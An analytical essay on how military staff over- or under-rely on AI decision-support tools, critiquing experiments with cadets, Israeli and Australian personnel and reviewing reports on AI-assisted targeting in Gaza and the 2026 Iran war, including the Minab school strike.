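*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment on West Point cadets, concludes that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. This goes slightly further than the evidence allows, because the experiment compared steady accuracy with varying accuracy. A mediocre but steady tool might also make its users complacent if they seldom found out about its errors.

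A more accurate tool can be safer even if staff become less vigilant when using it. If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time and an officer corrects 60 per cent of its errors, 40 errors get through in 1,000 outputs. If the tool improves to 99 per cent and the officer relaxes so much that he or she corrects only 10 per cent of its errors, 9 get through.

Relaxed checking becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the enemy brings in decoys and the tool's accuracy falls to 70 per cent, it makes 300 errors in 1,000 outputs. A relaxed officer who corrects only 10 per cent of them lets 270 through, whereas one who still corrects 60 per cent lets 120 through. War is likely to bring such a change, possibly just after a long run of exercises in which the tool did well.

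### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Few experiments on automation bias have used military tasks. The largest, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The samples were representative of all adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and of urban adults in China and Russia.

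Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. They then did ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft and some features partly or wholly hidden. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could then keep or change their answer.

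Horowitz and Kahn varied three things about the recommendation. It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still undergoing it, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not revise their answers.

They mainly wanted to know how reliance varied with people's background in AI. They measured that background with an index from 0 to 1, which combined a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience, including programming. They expected a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. People who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would rely on it about as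 much as they should.

The results had that shape. With other factors held at their averages, people with the lowest AI background changed their answer after AI advice in 20 per cent of rounds. The rate rose to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the AI background index. Using only the quiz scores gave a similar curve (22, 25 and 16 per cent), and using only familiarity gave a steeper rise (19, 29 and 22 per cent).

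The evidence is too thin to support a warning that short courses teach staff just enough to make them more likely to follow a tool when it is wrong. The curve includes every change of answer after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Like any simple count of switches, it measures how much people rely on the advice, not how often they follow it into error.

The downward half of the curve also rests on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the index, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The published coefficients put the peak at about 0.42 and reach 16 per cent only at a score of 1, which nobody had. At 0.9, roughly the highest score in the sample, the same equation gives about 19 per cent, which is hardly below where the curve started. The rise from no knowledge to some knowledge is therefore better supported than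 the fall to expert restraint. (And since nobody assigned people to learn about AI, the curve compares different people. It does not follow anyone through a course.)

A supplementary result from Horowitz and Kahn is more encouraging. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of answer changes that went from wrong to right rose from around 50 per cent for those with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This is closer to the goal of a training programme, because it concerns which advice people followed.

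The difficulty of the task is another limit of the study. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. A person who is more or less guessing loses little by taking advice from an adviser with "extensive testing", so many of the switches were probably reasonable. Participants could not know that the advice was right only about half the time, despite the adviser's supposed testing. An intelligence officer who can recognise the aircraft and has used the tool for a year is in a very different position.

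### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

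The error analysis included only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
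| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |

The first pair of percentages understates how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The adjusted rates are the better guide because they come from a regression on wrong-advice rounds only, which controlled for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap.

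The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and this difference is probably real for these two groups. It may partly reflect reluctance to change any answer, since a person who never changes an answer never makes this error, but the counts suggest that the cadets also showed some discernment. If about half of the rounds carried correct advice, as the random assignment implies, the cadets changed to a right answer on AI advice about 30 times and to a wrong one 20 times. The public changed to a right answer about 80 times and to a wrong one 143 times. The cadets' counts are small enough for chance to matter.

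The cause of the difference is much less certain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The academy selects its students, and cadets answering a request from their course director may have tried harder than members of the public taking a survey. Either selection or effort could explain the cadets' much higher practice scores. The regression adjusts for those scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill and an even less precise measure of effort. AI background had no significant effect in the same regression, which gives little support to the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

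The public sample also dates from 2022, three years before the cadets took the test. Kahn and colleagues answer that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is sound, but it does not address how people respond to advice labelled "AI", which is what the experiment measures. Between the two surveys, chatbots became an everyday tool for students, who also came across the references that chatbots make up. Kahn and colleagues say that some of the cadets' higher AI scores undoubtedly reflect this greater exposure. Testing a new sample of civilian students in 2025 would have separated the effect of the academy from that of the date.

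They also describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because the cadets paid attention to the adviser's record of testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it did not, while the public barely distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). That is a sensible response to a label, and a useful habit if the label is true. In this experiment, it wasn't informative, because the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The participants also had no feedback from which to learn how well either adviser really performed. A staff with the cadets' habit would depend heavily on whoever writes the label. (The paper also gives higher overall switching rates in its summary tables, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, than in its text, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, and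 does not reconcile them.)

The figures for algorithm aversion are the weakest part of the study. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. They conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias and that cadets were no less prone to aversion. But they count advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, received the same identification from the AI and kept the answer therefore appears to count as having rejected the advice.

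The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds carried correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused good advice nine times out of ten. It is far more likely that they already had the right answer in most of those 229 rounds. Suppose that they were right at the first attempt in 77 per cent of the 258 rounds, as they were during practice. Then they had agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 229 rounds and refused to be corrected in only about 30, which is 6 per cent of all 516 rounds rather than 44 per cent. The same calculation for the public, using its practice score of 52 per cent, leaves about 300 refusals, or 19 per cent.

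These estimates are rough because the real rounds had a time limit and partly hidden features. But they show that the groups could differ greatly, possibly in the cadets' favour, even though their rates of "aversion" are nearly identical. Checking this would require going back to the individual answers and counting only the rounds in which the participant and the AI disagreed.

The test also does not measure omission errors, as Kahn and colleagues point out, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. In every round, participants saw an aircraft on the screen and had to make a decision about it, whereas the analyst at the southern ford had the harder task of realising that there was something to look at.

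## Under-reliance: rejecting a tool when it is right

Most of the West Point cadets who appeared to refuse good advice had probably already reached the right answer. Other studies of under-reliance have a similar problem, because a refusal looks much the same whatever the reason. Algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice at least as good as the alternative, is only one possible reason.

Some researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" more loosely. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes it as a general preference for human forecasters. By that definition, a commander who prefers an experienced analyst to an untested program is averse, though the preference may be sensible. The paper also cites evidence that aversion comes partly from a feeling that human reasoning is easier to understand, and that people become less averse when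 they have some control over the algorithm's forecast.

### Other reasons for saying no

An officer who rejects the detection model's labels on a snowy morning because its training data included no snow has good reason for doubt, even if a particular label turns out to be correct.

Another analyst looks at the drone picture, sees a farm lorry and never reads the tool's label beside it. This analyst is confident in their own perception and would ignore a colleague's note on the picture just as readily, so the behaviour is not specific to machines.

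A third officer may accept that the software finds missile launchers better than the staff does but still believe that a machine should have no part in deciding whom to kill. More evidence of accuracy will not address this moral objection, because the officer does not dispute the software's accuracy.

Experiments can separate these reasons by changing one thing at a time. People who doubt the tool should accept its advice more often after seeing its test record, and people who trust their own eyes should do so when the picture is blurred. Attributing the same advice to a human analyst should increase acceptance among people who are averse to algorithms. It may also do so among people with moral objections, but unlike them, people with moral objections should not object to the same software when it plans fuel deliveries. No military experiment has yet made all of these comparisons, so each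 result has more than one possible explanation.

### Two thousand Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, has the strongest claim to have found algorithm aversion in a military setting. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar at the University of Haifa, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they replicated the interface and functions of a real targeting system and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, more than eight times the number of cadets in the West Point test.

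*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

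The abstract is slightly more cautious on the last point. It reports that "explainable AI" features, which show users part of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. In a comment under the Schneier on Security post, which cites the paper's figures, a reader reports that both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and that the scenarios in the second also showed three points of source data. The reader also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

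Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky gives the size of the gap. In a sample this large, a small difference can be statistically significant, so "strong evidence" of aversion need not mean strong aversion. A headquarters would want to know whether officers turned down 2 or 20 extra strikes per hundred.

The explanation result also needs cautious interpretation. If the reader describes the design correctly, the result comes from comparing two experiments, which may have differed in more than the information on the screen. The gap may also have closed because the source data persuaded people to accept the AI's targets, or because it made them more critical of the human analysts' targets. Greater acceptance of the AI's targets would be an improvement only if those targets were sound.

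### What a comparison by source can detect

Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming, often without data, that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends. He adds that this is a single study with clear limitations. His criticism of the scholars is fair, but it is unclear whether the study could have detected automation bias.

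The University of Haifa's web page for the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, asks whether decision-makers defer more to AI-generated intelligence or rely more on human assessments. Comparing approval rates for AI and human sources answers that question but does not rule out automation bias, because people can follow a tool without weighing the evidence and still follow human analysts even more willingly.

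Suppose a staff reviews 100 proposed targets, 80 valid and 20 invalid, and the evidence against the 20 is on file. The numbers below are invented to show how the same approval gap can arise in two ways.

| | Valid targets approved (of 80) | Invalid targets approved (of 20) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets from human analysts | 76 | 18 | 94 |
| Targets from AI, careful officers | 74 | 10 | 84 |
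| Targets from AI, averse officers | 66 | 18 | 84 |

Approval is ten points lower in both AI rows than for the human analysts. The careful officers' approval was lower because they rejected half of the invalid targets. The averse officers rejected 14 valid targets and still approved 18 of the 20 invalid ones. If they had evidence against those 18 and never weighed it, they showed both automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same session.

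Comparing sources can therefore show whether officers defer more to a recommendation labelled "AI", and in this study they evidently did not. This is useful to know because one reason people give for expecting automation bias is that machines seem objective. But the comparison cannot show how many bad targets officers accepted. To measure that, the researchers would have to include targets they knew to be wrong, make the contrary evidence available, and compare the results with those of officers who received no recommendation. The abstract doesn't mention any planted errors.

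A small, steady doubt about the software could also explain the effect of collateral damage, because it would look like an aversion that grows with the stakes. An officer might believe that the analysts identify targets correctly 90 per cent of the time and the software 85 per cent. If the officer wants to be 70 per cent sure before striking an isolated vehicle, both the analysts' target and the software's would be approved. Next to a block of flats, the officer might want to be 88 per cent sure and approve only the analysts' target, with no change in opinion of the software. Whether the doubt was justified would depend on the software's actual record.

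### Trainees who could see for themselves

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, studied 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy who could watch the scene themselves, whereas the Israeli participants had to decide how far to believe somebody else's information.

Each trainee played a gunner who controls a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint and covers colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Armed civilians and enemy fighters both moved through the area, so carrying a weapon did not make someone a target. The trainee's orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, an actor appeared and eventually pulled out either a firearm or a harmless device (a camera in one series, a phone in the other). The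 trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse or let the clip run out. A third of the clips carried correct text labels like those of object-recognition software, a third carried incorrect ones, and a third had none.

Fifty-four trainees saw clear footage in August 2024, and the labels made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that the pictures were so clear that trainees didn't need the labels. They darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 trainees in September, but again found no significant effect.

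| Labels on the clip | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these figures to the camera series alone, but they average out to its overall results, 77.6 and 69.4 per cent, so they apparently cover both series.)

With blurred footage, the trainees did best when the labels were wrong, but this is almost certainly due to chance. The percentages correspond to 75, 72 and 78 correct decisions out of 108, so they differ by at most six decisions.

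Because of the same small numbers, the study could have missed a real effect. If every decision counts as independent, which is a simplification because each trainee made 12 of them, the difference between correct and incorrect labels has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in the clear round and 12 in the blurred one. The blurred results are therefore compatible with correct labels helping by as much as 9 points or hurting by as much as 15. For one blurred scene, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' own model is 87 per cent with incorrect labels and 70 per cent with no labels, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that some of the ethical worry about such labels is unwarranted or at least premature, and that some of the optimism may be unfounded. The data support calling both the worry and the optimism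 premature, but they are too few to show that labels have no effect.

Setting aside the study's low statistical power, it was reasonable to ignore these labels. They were right only half the time on a two-way question, so they carried no information. In the blurred camera series, the trainees made the correct decision 49 per cent of the time, about what they would have achieved by following every label. The briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, and many said afterwards that they stopped trusting the labels once they had caught the first mistake.

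That reaction resembles the one described in the best-known paper on algorithm aversion, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which is subtitled "People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err". Giving up on a tool after one mistake is an error if the tool still does better than its user, but here the trainees had discovered something true about the labels. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments set the labels' accuracy at 80 per cent. Participants who ignored the labels would then do worse, and the experiment could measure by how much.

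### When one's own eyes are wrong

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, proposes a preference for direct perception as a further explanation. People tend to prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information, especially when the stakes are high. A trainee might think the labels are probably accurate and still feel more comfortable relying on their own eyesight, as they have all their life.

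The trainees' answers after each clip partly fit this account. With clear footage and correct labels, they answered 52 per cent of the time that the labels had no effect. With blurred footage, they gave this answer much less often, and the share of answers that correct labels had helped rose from 29 to 38 per cent. So the trainees felt they used the labels more when the footage was blurred, although their decisions showed no clear sign of it.

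The trainees were sometimes badly wrong to trust their own eyes. Many mistook the camera, which had an unusual shape, for a weapon. When clear footage showed a person in military clothing and the labels were incorrect, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if the person held a rifle and 32 per cent if the person held the camera. At that rate, about two trainees in three would have shot someone holding a camera. Most trainees were sure they had decided correctly even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred clips than with the clear ones.

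A correct label could have helped most in the clips where the person held a camera. However, the published model estimates one average effect for labels, whatever the person was holding. If labels saved some people with cameras but did nothing in the easy scenes, the average might not show it. A separate result for the camera clips would be more informative than the overall null finding, though it would rest on even fewer decisions.

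This doesn't show whether the trainees were averse to algorithms. To find out, the experiment would also have needed to attribute the same labels to a human spotter. If trainees had ignored the spotter too, confidence in their own perception would be the better explanation.

### What American officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied officers' attitudes directly in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose features the researcher varies at random to estimate how much each feature matters. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, in which he summarises the study, gives the sample as nearly a hundred officers and more than 800 ratings. It was a convenience sample, made up of officers he could reach, and does not represent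 the US military as a whole.

The officers imagined the US Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions differed in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, and the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

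Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, with trust falling by 0.31 from the lowest number of deaths to the highest. Raising precision from moderate to maximum increased trust by 0.11, and international regulation increased it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shares control with people. The officers trusted AI somewhat more for collecting intelligence than for strikes.

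These are attitudes, and not all of them are about whether the technology works. An officer may give a low score to a technology that kills hundreds of civilians out of disapproval, while expecting it to work exactly as its designers intended. The officers' written comments show the same mixture. One wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems without a human to hold accountable. Testing could show that a system meets that threshold, but it could not satisfy the moral demand for accountability. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." That may be aversion or principle, and the rating scale cannot separate them.

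Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical, and that this contradicts the claim that they defer uncritically to machines. His data show that officers distinguish between the systems described to them, but not that they distrust them much. Average ratings for most features were between about 0.6 and 0.7, above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. Only the highest level of civilian deaths brought the average below the midpoint, to 0.47. No officer rated the same capability operated by people instead of algorithms, so the survey cannot show whether officers prefer people.

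Above all, the survey respondents rated a description, which is different from accepting or rejecting an output. They had no recommendation to check and no way of being wrong. Lushenko (2023) had already warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. If approval and trust differ even within surveys, neither is a safe guide to what an officer does at a workstation.

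In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at American universities to become officers. These cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did. According to the Modern War Institute article, they were also more willing to work with less accurate technologies, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. The results are compatible, since a cadet may think well of AI in general and still check its output. The two studies tested different cadets, so they do not show whether the more trusting ones check less.

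The survey is less about staff work than its title suggests. Lushenko presents it as a study of strategic decision-making, but the officers rated a technology used on the ground, in the air or in space, in some cases for strikes. He argues that such attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another. They might, but a planner deciding whether to use a drafted course of action faces a smaller and more ordinary question than whether to trust an autonomous weapon.

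### Which conditions could explain the difference

Part of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because the studies measured different things. In the aircraft test, researchers counted people who followed wrong advice. In the Israeli experiments they compared approval of two sources, and in Australia they compared correct decisions with and without labels. Members of the public could follow a bad recommendation in the aircraft test while military personnel favoured human analysts in the Israeli experiments, without contradiction. Some differences in behaviour probably remain, and the conditions of the decision may explain them.

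Differences in stakes may explain why the Israeli result differed from that of the aircraft test. Horowitz and Kahn summarise earlier research as showing that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise. The Israeli result fits that pattern, and the aircraft test may have felt like a puzzle by comparison. But in the Israeli scenarios, collateral damage was a reason not to strike. Headquarters staff also face cases where doing nothing is the dangerous choice, as when software warns that a launcher is about to fire on a crowded base. A cautious officer might then be more inclined to accept the warning. An experiment could test whether high stakes make people avoid algorithms or just irreversible acts by making it more harmful to strike in some scenarios and more harmful to wait in others.

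People's ability to check the advice is at least as plausible an explanation. Israeli personnel reacted to the source of the information when they had little else to go on, but the difference disappeared when they had more detail. Australian trainees could look at the scene, and the labels hardly seemed to matter. This suggests that people rely on their opinion of the adviser when they cannot judge the advice, but it doesn't predict whether they will trust the advice too much or too little. The medical reviews found automation bias in tasks that were hard to verify, while the Israeli experiments found a preference for humans. A good prior opinion of the software might lead to automation bias and a poor one to a preference for humans, but nobody has varied both opinion and ease of checking in one military experiment.

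The effect of time pressure remains largely untested in military tasks. Participants in the aircraft test had to hurry, whereas some of the Australian trainees found their clips so slow that they felt no urgency. These studies also differ in nearly everything else, so comparing them tells us little about haste. The pathologists did not make harmful switches more often when rushed, but a pathologist has to give an estimate either way. For an officer with a queue of targets, the effect of haste may depend on what happens to the targets the officer does not review. Rushed staff will look averse to the tool if those targets drop off the list, but biased towards it if they go forward to the next stage.

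The largest gap in these studies is that they all recorded what individuals decided or felt, whereas in a headquarters several people handle a recommendation. One respected intelligence officer who dislikes a tool could turn a whole section against it, or a sceptic could keep quiet because everyone else seems satisfied. A planner might also rewrite an AI draft and present it as the section's own work, so that a commander who would have rejected it as AI output does not know where it came from. Researchers could test the effect of knowing the source by giving several staffs the same drafts, some sound and some flawed, and telling only half of the commanders which drafts came from software.

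## Human approval at high speed: reports from Gaza and Iran

Experimenters can tell participants that they are free to reject a recommendation, but in a war an officer's actual freedom to do so depends on the commander's orders and how many recommendations are waiting for review. Most public knowledge of how staff use AI targeting tools in combat comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

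### What makes an approval a judgement

Suppose the corps at the river gives one officer final approval of every proposed target. Whether that approval is a real judgement depends on whether the officer has enough time and independent information, is competent, and is free to refuse.

Information is independent if it comes from a source that does not share the tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A reviewer whose second source exposes 80 of the errors lets 20 through. If the second source copies its entries from the tool's own database, the reviewer lets all 100 through and becomes more confident in them. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would help catch errors that the AI introduced,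 but would do little about an outdated entry in a human-maintained file that the AI also reads.

Competence means knowing what a wrong target looks like and how the tool tends to fail. Sometimes it also means not intervening. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots not to touch the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch better. Kahn, a co-author of the West Point study, concludes that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. But a catapult launch is a narrow task that engineers have tested thousands of times, unlike identifying a building in a city at war.

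Officers are free to refuse a strike only if their refusal stops it, at least until someone looks again, and has no bad consequences for them. A target also should not go forward just because nobody objected.

An officer who lacks time, training or an independent source of information may gain little from having the others. For example, a trained officer who has an hour to spare but can consult only the tool's own database will still miss most of the database's errors.

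### Bias and orders

Two officers may each approve 200 targets in a shift without catching an error. The first had orders to compare each target with a second source and had time to do so, but stopped checking after a quiet week, which is automation bias. The second had orders to confirm only that the target was an adult man, and did so. An outsider would probably say both were rubber-stamping, but only the first officer needs training, because the second followed an order that itself needs to change.

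Kahn argues that armed forces can govern AI well because doctrine, testing and training give them so much control over the people who use it. The same control lets a headquarters impose a low standard of checking on everyone at once. The commander who sets that standard may also trust the tool too much, perhaps after seeing it demonstrated in good conditions, and a course for junior analysts will not correct that.

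### Lavender, Gospel and the twenty seconds

The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Lavender rates individuals in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that officers approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. One described spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, mainly to make sure that the target was male.

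Abraham also reports in the same article that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's identifications by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then authorised officers to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. If that is accurate, commanders accepted the tool's average reliability and told their officers not to look for the remaining errors. The 20-second checks would then be the result of an order. They would not contradict the Israeli experiments, in which participants preferred human analysts but had no such order.

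According to Abraham's sources, commanders also chose how high a rating a person needed to become a target, and sometimes lowered it when they wanted more targets. An average error rate can hide the effect of lowering it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict cut-off marks 10,000 people and is right about 95 per cent of them. A looser one adds another 10,000 and is right about 75 per cent of those. The whole list is still 85 per cent correct, but one in four of the added people is wrongly marked. If the sources are right, much of the harm would have come from the level of confidence that commanders accepted, and even a perfectly attentive officer ordered to accept that level could have prevented little of it.

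The Israeli military rejected Abraham's account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to Israeli accounts, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers review suggested targets in a "target room", and only a commander can order a strike.

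These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a directive sets out what officers should do, while Abraham's sources reported what they had done. If the six officers told the truth, their accounts establish that hasty approval happened where they served, but not how common it was. A 20-second approval could also be harmless if others had already spent hours on the file. Abraham's sources denied that anyone had, and the military holds the records that could settle the question.

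Later coverage has added less evidence than its volume suggests. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), an investigation into strikes in Gaza, questions both Lavender's accuracy and the extent of human input. It quotes David Kovar, a specialist with Pentagon contracts, as saying that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets. Kovar is an outside expert, so his opinion is weaker evidence on this point than another officer's testimony would be. By March 2026, an expert quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, had shortened the claim to "approved kills in 20 seconds, 10% error rate accepted" and added that the same systems were now in use over Iran. One officer's description of his own work was by then being presented as a general fact about Israeli targeting and applied to another war.

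### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US officials have openly credited AI with part of the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites several sources saying that tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions."

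Hegseth's statement may be true, but it leaves open how much judgement the people who decided were able to exercise. The Pentagon's published evidence is mostly about speed and use. In written testimony to a House committee in May, Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, supported its approach by citing a fourfold rise in users, an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption and a shorter time to coordinate targeting. None of these figures is an error rate. Stanley had earlier praised Maven for replacing eight or nine separate systems between which people moved detections by hand. That change surely removed copying mistakes, but it may also have removed occasions when someone looked at the target again.

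It is uncertain how many of the targets came from AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, repeats earlier reports that Maven, which includes Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US and Israeli forces struck about that many in the first 24 hours, but the similar totals don't show that the software picked them all. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the US military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. Even Congress had trouble finding out, to judge by NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

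### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US forces struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials have put the toll at more than 175.

Accounts of the error largely agree that the school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that a US database still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite pictures had for years shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

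Accounts of AI's role differ more. In March, anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti's sources blamed people outright. By October, however, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery all contributed. The New Indian Express adds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

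These accounts can all be true. People made the wrong entry, and an AI-assisted process may then have led from it to a strike faster and with fewer questions. The phrase "over-reliance on AI" is vague. It could mean that reviewers saw a target on Maven's screen and assumed the software had verified it (automation bias), or that planners shortened the review because the tool was fast (a fault in the procedure). It is unclear from the public accounts which of these happened, and they require different remedies.

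According to Albergotti, military lawyers usually scrutinise the list of fixed targets, and people check each target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer with only the outdated record would have had little reason to find anything odd. More time would not have helped such a reviewer much. An independent source would have, and one was available, since even a scan of Iranian business listings was enough to find the school. Albergotti's inference that AI might have prevented the strike is plausible, because software can compare images of every target on a list, including those that nobody thought suspicious. If so, the staff may have made too little use of image comparison while relying too much on another automated function.

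An official investigation began in March. In May, the admiral who heads US Central Command told Congress that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, and that the investigation was nearing its end, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released the investigation's report, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. Draft defence bills in the House and the Senate would force its release. Until the Pentagon releases the report, the finding about AI rests on anonymous descriptions of a document that the public cannot check.

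Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, observe that public debate has centred on the narrow question of whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September took a wider view. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the official page for the hearing, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon. The documents submitted for the record include Abraham's article on Lavender. The hearing therefore brought the concern to members of Congress but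 added no inside account of how reviewers in the Iran war worked.

### How many minutes for each target

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and, over a 30-day month, about 433 a day, or one every 3 minutes and 19 seconds.

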